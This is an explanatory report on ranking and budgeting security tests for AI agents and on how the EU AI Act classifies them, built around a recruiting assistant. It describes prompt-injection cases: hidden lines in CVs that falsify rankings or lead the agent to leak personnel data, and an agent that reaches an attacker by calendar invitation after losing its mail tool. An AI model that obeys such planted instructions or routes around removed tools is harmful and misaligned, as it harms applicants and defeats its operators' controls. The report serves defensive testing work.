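The list of outcomes is finite because the assistant has only four tools and the company cares about only a few features of what each one does. The mail tool can send any number of different messages, but the company cares only about who receives a message, whose data it contains and whether it is true. Ten thousand CVs that lead to the same leak count as one outcome. A tool that runs code is harder to deal with because code can do anything its account permits, so testers should list what the account can reach.

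A finite list of harmful outcomes can still be incomplete. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, an agent that had lost its mail tool contacted the attacker through a calendar invitation, which a list of harmful emails would not include. It helps to describe the outcome without naming a tool, as in "private data leaves the company". Harm that needs no tool call, such as a recruiter believing a false statement about an applicant, is also easy to forget. People also leave out outcomes they don't recognise as harmful.

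### How much one list can miss

Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO, a framework that examines agents and their interactions, to identify 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol. They then measured how many of those threats STRIDE-GPT also found. STRIDE-GPT uses a language model to draft a list of threats based on STRIDE, an older checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. People apply STRIDE to a system's components and the data that flows between them.

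They ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol, which produced 124 threat descriptions. A second language model then judged whether these descriptions covered each threat in the catalogue. It matched 32 of the 48 fully or partly and 16 not at all. Aviv and colleagues checked the 32 matches by hand and changed one from full to partial, giving these final figures:

| Kind of threat | Full match | Partial match | No match |
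|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what an agent reads or signs | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Impersonating someone with authority | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Compromising software or sources of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reusing or altering a transaction's state | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 |

Two outside specialists then considered whether the 16 unmatched threats were real and distinct from the matched ones. They disagreed about one, but after discussion accepted all 16.

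A team that relied only on these STRIDE-GPT runs would therefore have missed about a third of the catalogue. The true gap could be smaller, because nobody rechecked the judge's 16 "no match" verdicts against the 124 descriptions, and further runs might have found more threats. However, STRIDE-GPT and the catalogue were based on the same description of the protocol's life cycle and security properties, which may have increased their overlap. All 124 descriptions fitted somewhere in the catalogue, which is mildly reassuring about its completeness, but the shared starting point could also have led both methods to miss the same threats.

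Different testing methods also miss different threats. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that reads code and settings, compares the rules that different parts of the system follow, and attacks a test copy. They tried it on 18 combinations of threat and deployment type. Reading code and settings found 10 of the 18 in every run, while the attacks found only 2 in every run. All three methods together found 14. The comparison somewhat understates what attacks can find, because the scanner tried them only for threats with a ready-made attack procedure.

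The recruiting company would need a few hours to make a second list with a different method. It should have that list and a review of the assistant's code and settings before it uses any of its 1,000 attempts.

### Likelihood-by-impact matrices

The usual way to order such a list is with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown in green, yellow or red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices partly to this simplicity and to the belief that they suit projects with little or no data.

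*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10 percent. The other pairs may share a rating even when the two risks differ greatly in size.

Errors in a risk matrix are worst when the more likely events tend to do less damage. For example, a matrix might split likelihood at 50 percent a year and loss at £50,000. It rates a risk High if it is above both thresholds, Medium if above one and Low if above neither.

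| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Likelihood × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | 65% | £10,000 | Medium | £6,500 |
| In between | 40% | £35,000 | Low | £14,000 |
| Rare and serious | 10% | £65,000 | Medium | £6,500 |

The largest risk gets the lowest rating. In all three rows, the likelihood in percentage points and the loss in thousands of pounds add up to 75. Among risks that follow this pattern, every Low risk is larger than every Medium one, so the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's proof, calls the information from a matrix in this situation "worse than useless".

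There are signs of this pattern in agents. In NIST's hijacking tests, attempts to steal the user's files seldom succeeded but would have done great damage. In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that finds satellite images and used a model to score each attack from 0 to 1 by how far it got. Attempts to manipulate the agent's calls to the image service had the lowest average score, 0.091, compared with 0.224 for provoking inappropriate language and 0.190 for leading the agent off topic. But some of the manipulation attempts scored 1.0. A team that ordered its tests by average score would test the tool calls last, even though an attacker can do more harm through them than by provoking inappropriate language.

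A risk matrix can still separate obvious extremes, and filling one in prompts people to discuss what could go wrong. But lack of data is a poor reason to prefer a matrix to numerical ranges. Someone who calls a likelihood "low" usually has a rough range in mind, and writing it down takes no more knowledge than choosing the word.

### Attack-defence trees

A matrix treats each attack as a single event, although many attacks take several steps. An attack-defence tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that lead to it branching out below, and defences attached to the steps they make harder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds such trees for a healthcare assistant and gives each step at the bottom a CVSS exploitability score, with most scores taken from similar known software flaws.

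When any one of several steps is enough (OR), their combined score is the highest individual score, because the attacker can pick the easiest step. When the attacker needs all of them (AND), it is the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. Steps that must happen in order follow the same rule as AND. Damage enters the calculation once, at the top of the tree.

In one path, an attacker uses prompt injection to alter medical advice. The attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model, and there are five ways to do so:

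- hijack a user's account (2.84)
- hijack a user's computer (3.89)
- be a malicious user (2.84)
- steal a key to the service (2.07)
- intercept the connection (2.22)

This is an OR, so the result is 3.89. Injecting the prompt also scores 3.89, so the lower of the two scores is 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a High loss of integrity gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the path with different defences. The last column applies the CVSS formula to their results.

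| Defences on | Gaining control | Injecting | Whole path | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| All five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| The injection only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Both | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Adding human approval to the defences at all five entry points does not change the score, although Nagaraja and Bahsi put approval in their most expensive category. Hardening only one entry point also does little, because an attacker can use another.

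A tree like this helps find steps that many attacks share. In the recruiting assistant, stealing personnel files and leaking staff pay data both require searching the files and then sending email. Testing whether the assistant will send personnel data at all covers part of both paths.

The scores are less useful for deciding which path to test first, because many of the paths in the study score about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of serious attacks on a network with no defences. They advise paying more attention to how far a defence lowers a score and to which parts of a path are difficult.

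Taking the highest or lowest score also ignores the number of steps or alternative routes in an attack. If an attack needs two independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds 25 percent of the time, but the AND rule would give 50 percent. If there are five independent routes that each work 20 percent of the time, an attacker who tries them all has a 67 percent chance of success, but the OR rule would give 20 percent. CVSS scores are not probabilities, so the rules do not make this exact error with them, but they still ignore the number of steps or routes.

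Another rule can lower the score without the system being any safer. The injection step gets the attack complexity, Low or High, that most of the ways in have, and a tie counts as High. In the example, four are Low and one is High. If an analyst thought of three more ways in with High complexity, the tie would lower the injection score to 2.22 and the base score from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the four easy ways in would still be open.

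### Quantitative scenario models

A scenario model uses estimated quantities instead of severity scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts an attack by the probability that the whole sequence of steps succeeds and by the harm if it does. The method was designed for several large-scale risks from AI, including biological weapons and loss of control, and has been tested most on AI-assisted cyberattacks. The same calculation works when the agent is the target of the attack.

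Assessors first combine types of attacker, target and attack into scenarios. One set of categories gives 560 combinations, which they reduce by removing implausible ones and favouring those with historical precedents. For each remaining scenario, experts give a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value for every quantity needed to calculate the harm. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times and calculates the harm each time, which gives a range of possible losses.

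For the recruiting assistant, the probability of a leak could have three parts. Suppose a hidden instruction reaches the model in 90 percent of attempts, the model searches the personnel files in 20 percent of those cases, and it sends the result in 25 percent of those searches.

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.045

The attack would succeed 4.5 percent of the time. Testers could measure each part separately by inserting text at the right point.

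Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but Murray and colleagues warn against dividing a scenario too finely. Experts may imagine a different attack at each step, and the combined estimate then describes no attack that could happen. To check their review process, the researchers falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before giving them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, and spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

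Scenario models can also guide testing by showing which uncertain quantities affect the result most. Murray and colleagues estimate the quantities mainly from benchmarks, partly because adversarial tests apply to one AI model and soon go out of date. This objection matters less to a company with a single assistant, which needs results only for the model it uses.

### Automated search

The methods above rank known attacks, while an automated search looks for new ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that starts with a collection of attack prompts, has a language model write variations, and keeps those that expose a failure or differ from the prompts already collected. Experts rate each confirmed finding from 1 to 10 for severity (S), breadth (B), novelty (N) and reproducibility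 (R). Breadth means how easily similar prompts cause the same failure.

Score = 0.4S + 0.2B + 0.2N + 0.2R

With the same budget, the search found 47 flaws in the model GPT-OSS-20B, while an existing automated method found 23 and three human experts found 12. These flaws were in the model's responses to prompts, not in the actions of a complete agent with working tools, so the counts don't show how many harmful actions such a search would find.

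The score suits researchers better than companies. A known trick that leaks personnel files might get 9 for severity, 5 for breadth, 1 for novelty and 5 for reproducibility, for an overall score of 5.8. A new way to make the assistant write clumsy rejections might get 5, 8, 9 and 8 on the same measures, for an overall score of 7.0, which meets the study's threshold for high severity. Yet the company has more reason to worry about the known trick, because more applicants will have heard of it. The company could keep the search and leave novelty out of the score.

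### An example with 1,000 attempts

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The recruiting company considers the four harmful outcomes from the start of this section. For simplicity, it assumes that each failure rate has one of two values.

| Outcome | Opportunities a year | Loss each time | Possible failure rates | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record goes to a stranger | 2 attacks | £250,000 | 1% or 10%, equally likely | £27,500 |
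| Cheat rises in the ranking | 50 attacks | £2,000 | 5% (60% likely) or 30% (40% likely) | £15,000 |
| Applicant learns staff pay | 1,000 messages | £4,000 | 0.1% (90% likely) or 1% (10% likely) | £7,600 |
| Invitation goes to the wrong person | 300 invitations | £500 | 0.5% or 2%, equally likely | £1,875 |

For the personnel record, the average failure rate is 5.5 percent, so the expected loss is 2 × £250,000 × 0.055 = £27,500. If the company tested in order of expected loss, it would start there.

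But a test is worth running only if the company might act differently because of the result. Suppose each of the four outcomes has its own safeguard that works perfectly, and the company decides on each safeguard separately. It should add a safeguard if the expected loss from that outcome is greater than the safeguard's cost.

| Outcome | Safeguard and yearly cost | Pays for itself above | Choice without a test | Chance that knowing the true rate changes the choice | Average yearly gain from knowing |
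|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record goes to a stranger | No personnel search once an application is open, £4,000 | 0.8% | Add it | 0% | £0 |
| Cheat rises in the ranking | Recruiter reads every shortlisted CV, £18,000 | 18% | Leave it out | 40% | £4,800 |
| Applicant learns staff pay | Recruiter approves every message about pay, £20,000 | 0.5% | Leave it out | 10% | £2,000 |
| Invitation goes to the wrong person | Software matches invitations to application numbers, £2,250 | 1.5% | Leave it out | 50% | £375 |

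The leak to a stranger has the largest expected loss but comes last when the company ranks tests by their chance of changing a decision. Even at the lower failure rate, the expected loss is £5,000 a year, more than the safeguard costs, so the company should add the safeguard without measuring how often the attack works. Testing wherever uncertainty is greatest could also waste attempts on this attack, because the company's estimate for it covers a tenfold range.

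The misdirected invitation moves from last place to first because the company thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 1.5 percent. But little money depends on the answer. There is a 50 percent chance that the rate is 2 percent, in which case the safeguard saves £3,000 and costs £2,250, a gain of £750. Multiplying the chance of a changed decision by the gain puts the falsified ranking first, then staff pay, then invitations.

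The company might divide its attempts like this:

- 200 on falsified rankings, with 40 wordings run five times each. It would expect about 10 successes at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one.
- 600 on ordinary requests that involve pay, with no attacker. If it treats three or more leaks as a sign of the higher rate, it has about a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and a 6 percent chance of missing a real problem.
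- 50 on checking that the personnel search really is off once an application is open, including when text from the CV remains in the conversation.
- 150 on exploration.

The 600 ordinary runs can also test invitations if each one asks the assistant to invite someone who shares a surname with another applicant. The company would then expect about 3 mistakes at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

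The result depends heavily on what the company counts as a loss. If including the harm to the applicant who missed an interview raises the cost of a falsified ranking from £2,000 to £3,000, the expected loss becomes £22,500. The company would then have recruiters read the shortlisted CVs unless a test showed that this was unnecessary.

### Leaving some attempts unranked

The ranking includes only outcomes that someone thought of, and its order depends on guesses about how often each failure would occur and how much harm it would cause. Testers can find outcomes missing from the ranking only by spending part of the budget on exploration.

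A search for flaws needs a rule to keep it broad. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover all six of their categories, the search still found 44 flaws, but they fell into only two categories. An automated attacker with no such rule keeps returning to attacks that already work, and human testers may do the same.

The recruiting company could pair each of the four sources of text the model reads (applications, notes in personnel files, saved reasons and delivery notices) with each of the assistant's four tools. Delivery notices are included, even though they look harmless, because a recipient's mail server can write part of the text. This makes 16 pairs, so 150 attempts allow about nine for each. In each attempt, testers try to cause any improper use of the tool, and they check every action the assistant took instead of looking for one expected result.

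Nine attempts will probably find only common failures, because a failure has to occur in about 28 percent of attempts to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. When exploration finds a failure, the company can add it to the list and estimate its likelihood and cost as it did for the others.

### When to stop

A company can stop testing once no plausible result would change its decision. If 15 of the first 50 attempts to falsify a ranking succeed, it can skip the other 150, because a 5 percent failure rate would almost never produce so many successes. If none of the 200 attempts succeeds, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5 percent, but that is far below the 18 percent at which the safeguard pays for itself.

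Exploration has no such threshold, so the company has to judge when new findings have become too rare to justify more testing. Wei and colleagues found 47 flaws with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. Most companies could reasonably stop once new flaws become that rare.

Many flaws may have remained even though this search had trouble finding more. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in far more scenarios than human attackers did, so when a method stops finding flaws, changing the method may find more than adding attempts.

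### When to test again

Ghosh and colleagues warn that changes to an agent's model, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it is finished. After each change, a company needs to repeat only the parts of the analysis that the change affects.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every measured failure rate | All the ranked outcomes again, plus some exploration |
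| New tool or wider permissions | The list of harmful outcomes | Paths from every source of text to the new power |
| New data source | The list of people who can write to the model | Paths from that source to every tool |
| New instructions or safeguards | Failure rates on the paths they affect | Those paths, and some ordinary tasks to check that they still work |

A new model needs the widest retest because it can be better overall but still worse on one path. If the model's provider can update it without notice, the company could run a small fixed set of tests every week and rerun the full test suite if the results change.

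A new tool can add more risk than it first appears to. If the recruiting assistant gains access to a calendar, the company has to consider both unwanted meetings and the possibility that personnel records could leak through the calendar.

Some changes require a new calculation but few new tests. If attempts to cheat the ranking double from 50 to 100 a year, the assistant's failure rate may stay the same, but the expected loss rises from £15,000 to £30,000 and the £18,000 safeguard becomes worthwhile. If the increase comes from a template that applicants are sharing, the company should also test that template, because it may work better than anything in the original 200 attempts.

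## The EU AI Act's risk tiers applied to agents

In the European Union, a company's legal duties for an agent depend mainly on what the agent is for, rather than on how often it fails in tests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the Act defines risk in the usual way, by the likelihood and severity of harm, but companies don't have to estimate either to place a system in a tier. Lawmakers decided in advance which uses carry extra duties, and companies check whether their system is for one of those uses.

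### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview from the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk.

| Usual label | What the Act provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Reading employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons |
| High risk | Duties that include risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight | Ranking job applicants |
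| Limited risk | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or to mark generated content | A chatbot that answers customers |
| Minimal or no risk | Voluntary codes of conduct | A spam filter |

"High-risk" is the only tier that the Act's articles use as a category of system. Article 1 lists prohibited practices, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules for "certain AI systems". "Limited risk" and "minimal risk" are shorthand that the Commission also uses. Commentators disagree on the number of tiers. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) describes four, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes three, leaving out limited risk.

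The Act's risk tiers overlap, although they are usually drawn as a pyramid. If the recruiting assistant corresponds with applicants, its provider must meet the high-risk requirements and also ensure that applicants know they are dealing with AI. Even the lowest tier involves some duties, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, keeps a rule that companies must support AI literacy among staff who work with any AI system.

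### Separate rules for models

The tiers apply to AI systems, such as a complete agent with its tools. The language model inside the agent is usually a "general-purpose AI model", which is covered by separate rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Model providers must, among other things, document their models and give information to companies that build on those models.

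The most capable models fall into a further category, "systemic risk", the Act's term for effects that could spread widely through society. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the systemic risks they find.

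Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law doesn't specify which evaluations count as good evidence. When they scored 18 models by the worst result for each test item instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A provider could therefore make the same model look much safer or more dangerous by choosing how to combine its results.

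A Code of Practice for model providers prioritises four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A hidden line in a CV that falsifies one candidate's ranking fits none of these, so the recruiting company can't rely on the model developer's systemic-risk tests to cover it. The model's category also doesn't determine the agent's tier, since an agent built on a systemic-risk model may be in the lowest tier and one built on a small model may be high-risk.

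### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk tier. Under the product-safety route, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess that product. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only assists the user or improves performance.

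The other route, the list of uses in Annex III, matters more for office agents. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count, though the Commission can add new ones under certain conditions.

The most detailed guidance on Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The public consultation ended on 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

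### The exceptions and the rule on profiling

A system whose use is listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk tier if it meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples here come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Booking interviews, or checking that a lawyer is on the official register |
| (b) It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in the finished work |
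| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence them without proper human review | Auditing old hiring decisions with anonymised data |
| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Converting applications to another file format |

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that files documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because the label may influence whoever makes the decision. Meeting a condition is enough for a provider to leave the tier, even if some risk remains. A provider that meets none can't leave by showing that its system does little harm.

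None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count, because it may not involve judging them. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. Condition (c) could exempt such a tool, but this one stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

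A provider that relies on an exception must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus simplified registration but still requires it.

### The recruiting assistant

The recruiting assistant is high-risk because Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. One of the Commission's examples is almost the same product, a system that compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking, such as a top five, which recruiters may overrule.

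The assistant is still high-risk even though the recruiter can overrule it. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose, and providers of high-risk systems have to arrange human oversight anyway. The company couldn't use the exception for preparatory tasks either, because ranking applicants means evaluating them. The ranking is also profiling, so none of the exceptions apply.

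Splitting the assistant into several smaller agents wouldn't take it out of the high-risk tier. If one agent extracted skills from CVs, another scored them and a third wrote the shortlist, the draft guidelines would have the company classify them as one system. The guidelines apply this to agents that work through linked actions if the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component can stay outside the tier only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

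The company could leave the tier by changing the assistant's purpose. A version that stored CVs in a searchable database, booked interviews and acknowledged applications would match several exempt examples. It would have to avoid evaluating applicants, but a recruiter could still ask it which ones looked strongest.

If the company builds the assistant for its own use, it is both the provider (which develops the system and puts it into service under its own name) and the deployer (which uses it). If it buys the assistant, the vendor is normally the provider. A British company would also come under the Act if it used the rankings in the EU, for instance to fill a post in Dublin.

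### A general office agent asked to rank applicants

Suppose the company has no recruiting assistant, but its staff use a software vendor's general office agent to read documents, fill in spreadsheets and send email. A manager puts forty CVs in a folder and asks the agent to rank them for the accounts post. An applicant who misses an interview because of a bad ranking suffers the same harm as if the recruiting assistant had ranked them.

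An agent's tier depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to decide whether the system is high-risk before putting it on the market. That works well for software with one job, but someone may give an agent with open-ended input a new purpose months later by typing a sentence, and no provider can list all those purposes in advance.

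The draft guidelines deal with this by counting a failure to exclude high-risk uses against the vendor. If its materials present an agent as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs is for an office agent. The results for the manager's request would be:

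| What the vendor's materials do | The agent's tier | Who probably has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise the ranking of applicants | High-risk | The vendor |
| Offer help with any office task and exclude nothing | High-risk | The vendor |
| Exclude recruitment in the terms of service but show it in a demonstration | High-risk | The vendor |
| Exclude all high-risk uses clearly in every document | Not high-risk when sold | The manager's company, if it has changed the agent's intended purpose |

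The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks vendors may find it hard to rebut. Many vendors openly promote their products for personnel work and legal research.

A vendor that offers an agent for any office task has arguably specified all office tasks as uses, including recruitment, and it would be odd if vaguer advertising led to lighter duties. Still, one could reasonably object that the presumption stretches Article 3, because a vendor that never mentions recruitment hasn't specified it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled whether a provider's description is enough to avoid the high-risk tier or whether authorities may look at how people actually use an agent, and it welcomes the draft guidelines for making this clearer.

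Vendors will have a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses, because otherwise they could have to meet the requirements for ranking job applicants, marking exams and scoring borrowers. The draft requires the documents to state these limits clearly and consistently, but it doesn't explicitly require the agent to refuse excluded uses. A vendor could therefore shift most of the legal burden to its customers while its agent continued to rank CVs on request.

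### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the provider's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If the vendor has excluded recruitment, the manager's request is a good example.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sensibly advises providers to ask what deployers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself put a system in the high-risk tier. It matters mainly under Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks such misuse creates. If a proper exclusion keeps the office agent outside the tier, Article 9 doesn't require its vendor to assess what happens when managers ignore the exclusion.

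Prompt injection doesn't fit this definition well, because an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV isn't using the agent in the ordinary sense. The Act's cybersecurity requirements cover such attacks more directly.

### Who becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The European Commission confirms that the last case can include general-purpose systems.

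It is unclear whether one manager's request changes the intended purpose. If the company told all its managers to rank applicants with the office agent, it would be hard to argue that the purpose had not changed. A single request against company policy looks more like misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) uses almost the same example and concludes that the duties fall on the agent's provider, even though an employee started the high-risk use. It relies on the Commission's statement that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. But that statement is about people who supervise a system's output, not people who choose its task. Under the draft guidelines, the conclusion is probably wrong if the vendor properly excluded recruitment, and right if it didn't.

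*Boiling the Frog* also warns that the Commission's approach to linked actions could make all general-purpose models high-risk. The warning is overstated, because the approach applies to systems, not models, and only when the linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

A company that becomes the provider may struggle to meet its duties, because it would need technical documentation for an agent that it didn't design and can't inspect. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate and supply information, but not if that provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion that shifts the duties to the company can therefore also free the original provider from helping with them.

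### What providers have to test

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Because fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, the provider of the recruiting assistant must consider unfair rankings that no attacker caused, which CVSS leaves out.

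Providers must test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and probability thresholds that the Act lets them choose beforehand. Suppose the assistant's provider decides that a hidden instruction may change the ranking in no more than 0.5 percent of attempts. To be 95 percent confident of meeting that threshold, the provider would need to see about 600 independent attempts, all of which fail.

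Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be resilient to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting a vulnerability. The article's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden line that changes a ranking fits the general wording well.

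The article requires only an appropriate level of security, so one successful injection doesn't automatically make an agent non-compliant. If it did, hardly any agent that reads outside text could comply, because nobody has a complete defence against injection. But so loose a standard gives providers and authorities little guidance when they disagree about whether a 3 percent injection success rate is acceptable.

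If a product meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity covers them, the product also counts as meeting the corresponding cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider would still have to show that the assistant is accurate and robust.

Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the system before it goes on sale. National authorities can examine the system later and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

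### Missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into specific procedures. If a provider follows one, authorities assume it has met the corresponding requirements unless evidence shows otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity.

The European Parliament reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. A provider can therefore follow a finished standard to organise its paperwork, but has no harmonised standard for how many injection attacks to try or what failure rate to accept.

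General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and the Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026. Model providers can follow the Code of Practice, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### The current timetable

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Lawmakers postponed those duties because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities.

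| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
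| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The transparency duties took effect on their original date. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on the duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before they took effect.

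The recruiting assistant's provider has about a year to prepare, and may have longer. A system already on the market before a cut-off date can stay exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A vendor that sold one copy before the cut-off could keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements.

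This grace period suits software that rarely changes better than it suits agents. A vendor may replace an agent's model several times a year or connect it to new tools. The Omnibus doesn't specify which of these changes count as significant. A vendor that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid large changes, even ones that would make the agent safer.

Supervision will also depend on whether the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the agent and its underlying model. If so, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise the agent. National authorities will supervise most other agents, including the recruiting company's assistant if it is built on another company's model.

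### Whether the Act fits agents

Scholars disagree about how well these rules suit agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the high-risk tier depends on an agent's area of use, not its architecture. This is an advantage because an applicant who loses a job through an unfair ranking is harmed just as much when a simple program produced it, and because lawmakers don't have to rewrite Annex III whenever developers find a new way to build software.

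*Boiling the Frog* argues that with agents, regulators need to examine continuing action in a working environment rather than a model's separate outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses more on timing, because it is hard to know how people will use a general-purpose agent before it is on the market. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* says that lawmakers and the Commission set the tiers by assessing risk in the abstract, but that the criteria still leave part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers.

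Much of this disagreement depends on which agents people have in mind. The Act suits the recruiting assistant quite well, because the assistant has one main job, that job is on the high-risk list, and the provider can test for it. The Act suits the office agent much less well, because how the vendor describes the agent can decide whether it is high-risk, and the company that ends up with the duties may be the one least able to test it.

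Lawmakers have already tried a different approach for AI that makes non-consensual sexual images. The new ban covers systems intended to make such images, and also systems for which they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A disclaimer alone isn't enough. A similar rule for recruitment would give the office agent's vendor a reason to make the agent refuse to rank candidates. But a manager could instead ask which five people to call first, and the vendor would have to recognise that as the same request.

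## How security scores and legal tiers relate

The AI Act sorts systems by what they are for, so an agent's security scores, which rate its flaws, don't determine its legal tier. A company may be tempted to infer the tier from the scores because it may have them long before it has worked out the tier, and because the terms are similar ("High" is a severity band and "high-risk" is a legal tier).

| | CVSS | AIVSS | EU AI Act tier |
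|---|---|---|---|
| What people assess | One flaw | One flaw, plus what the agent can do | A whole system and its intended purpose |
| Harm counted | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | The same, raised for the agent's capabilities | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
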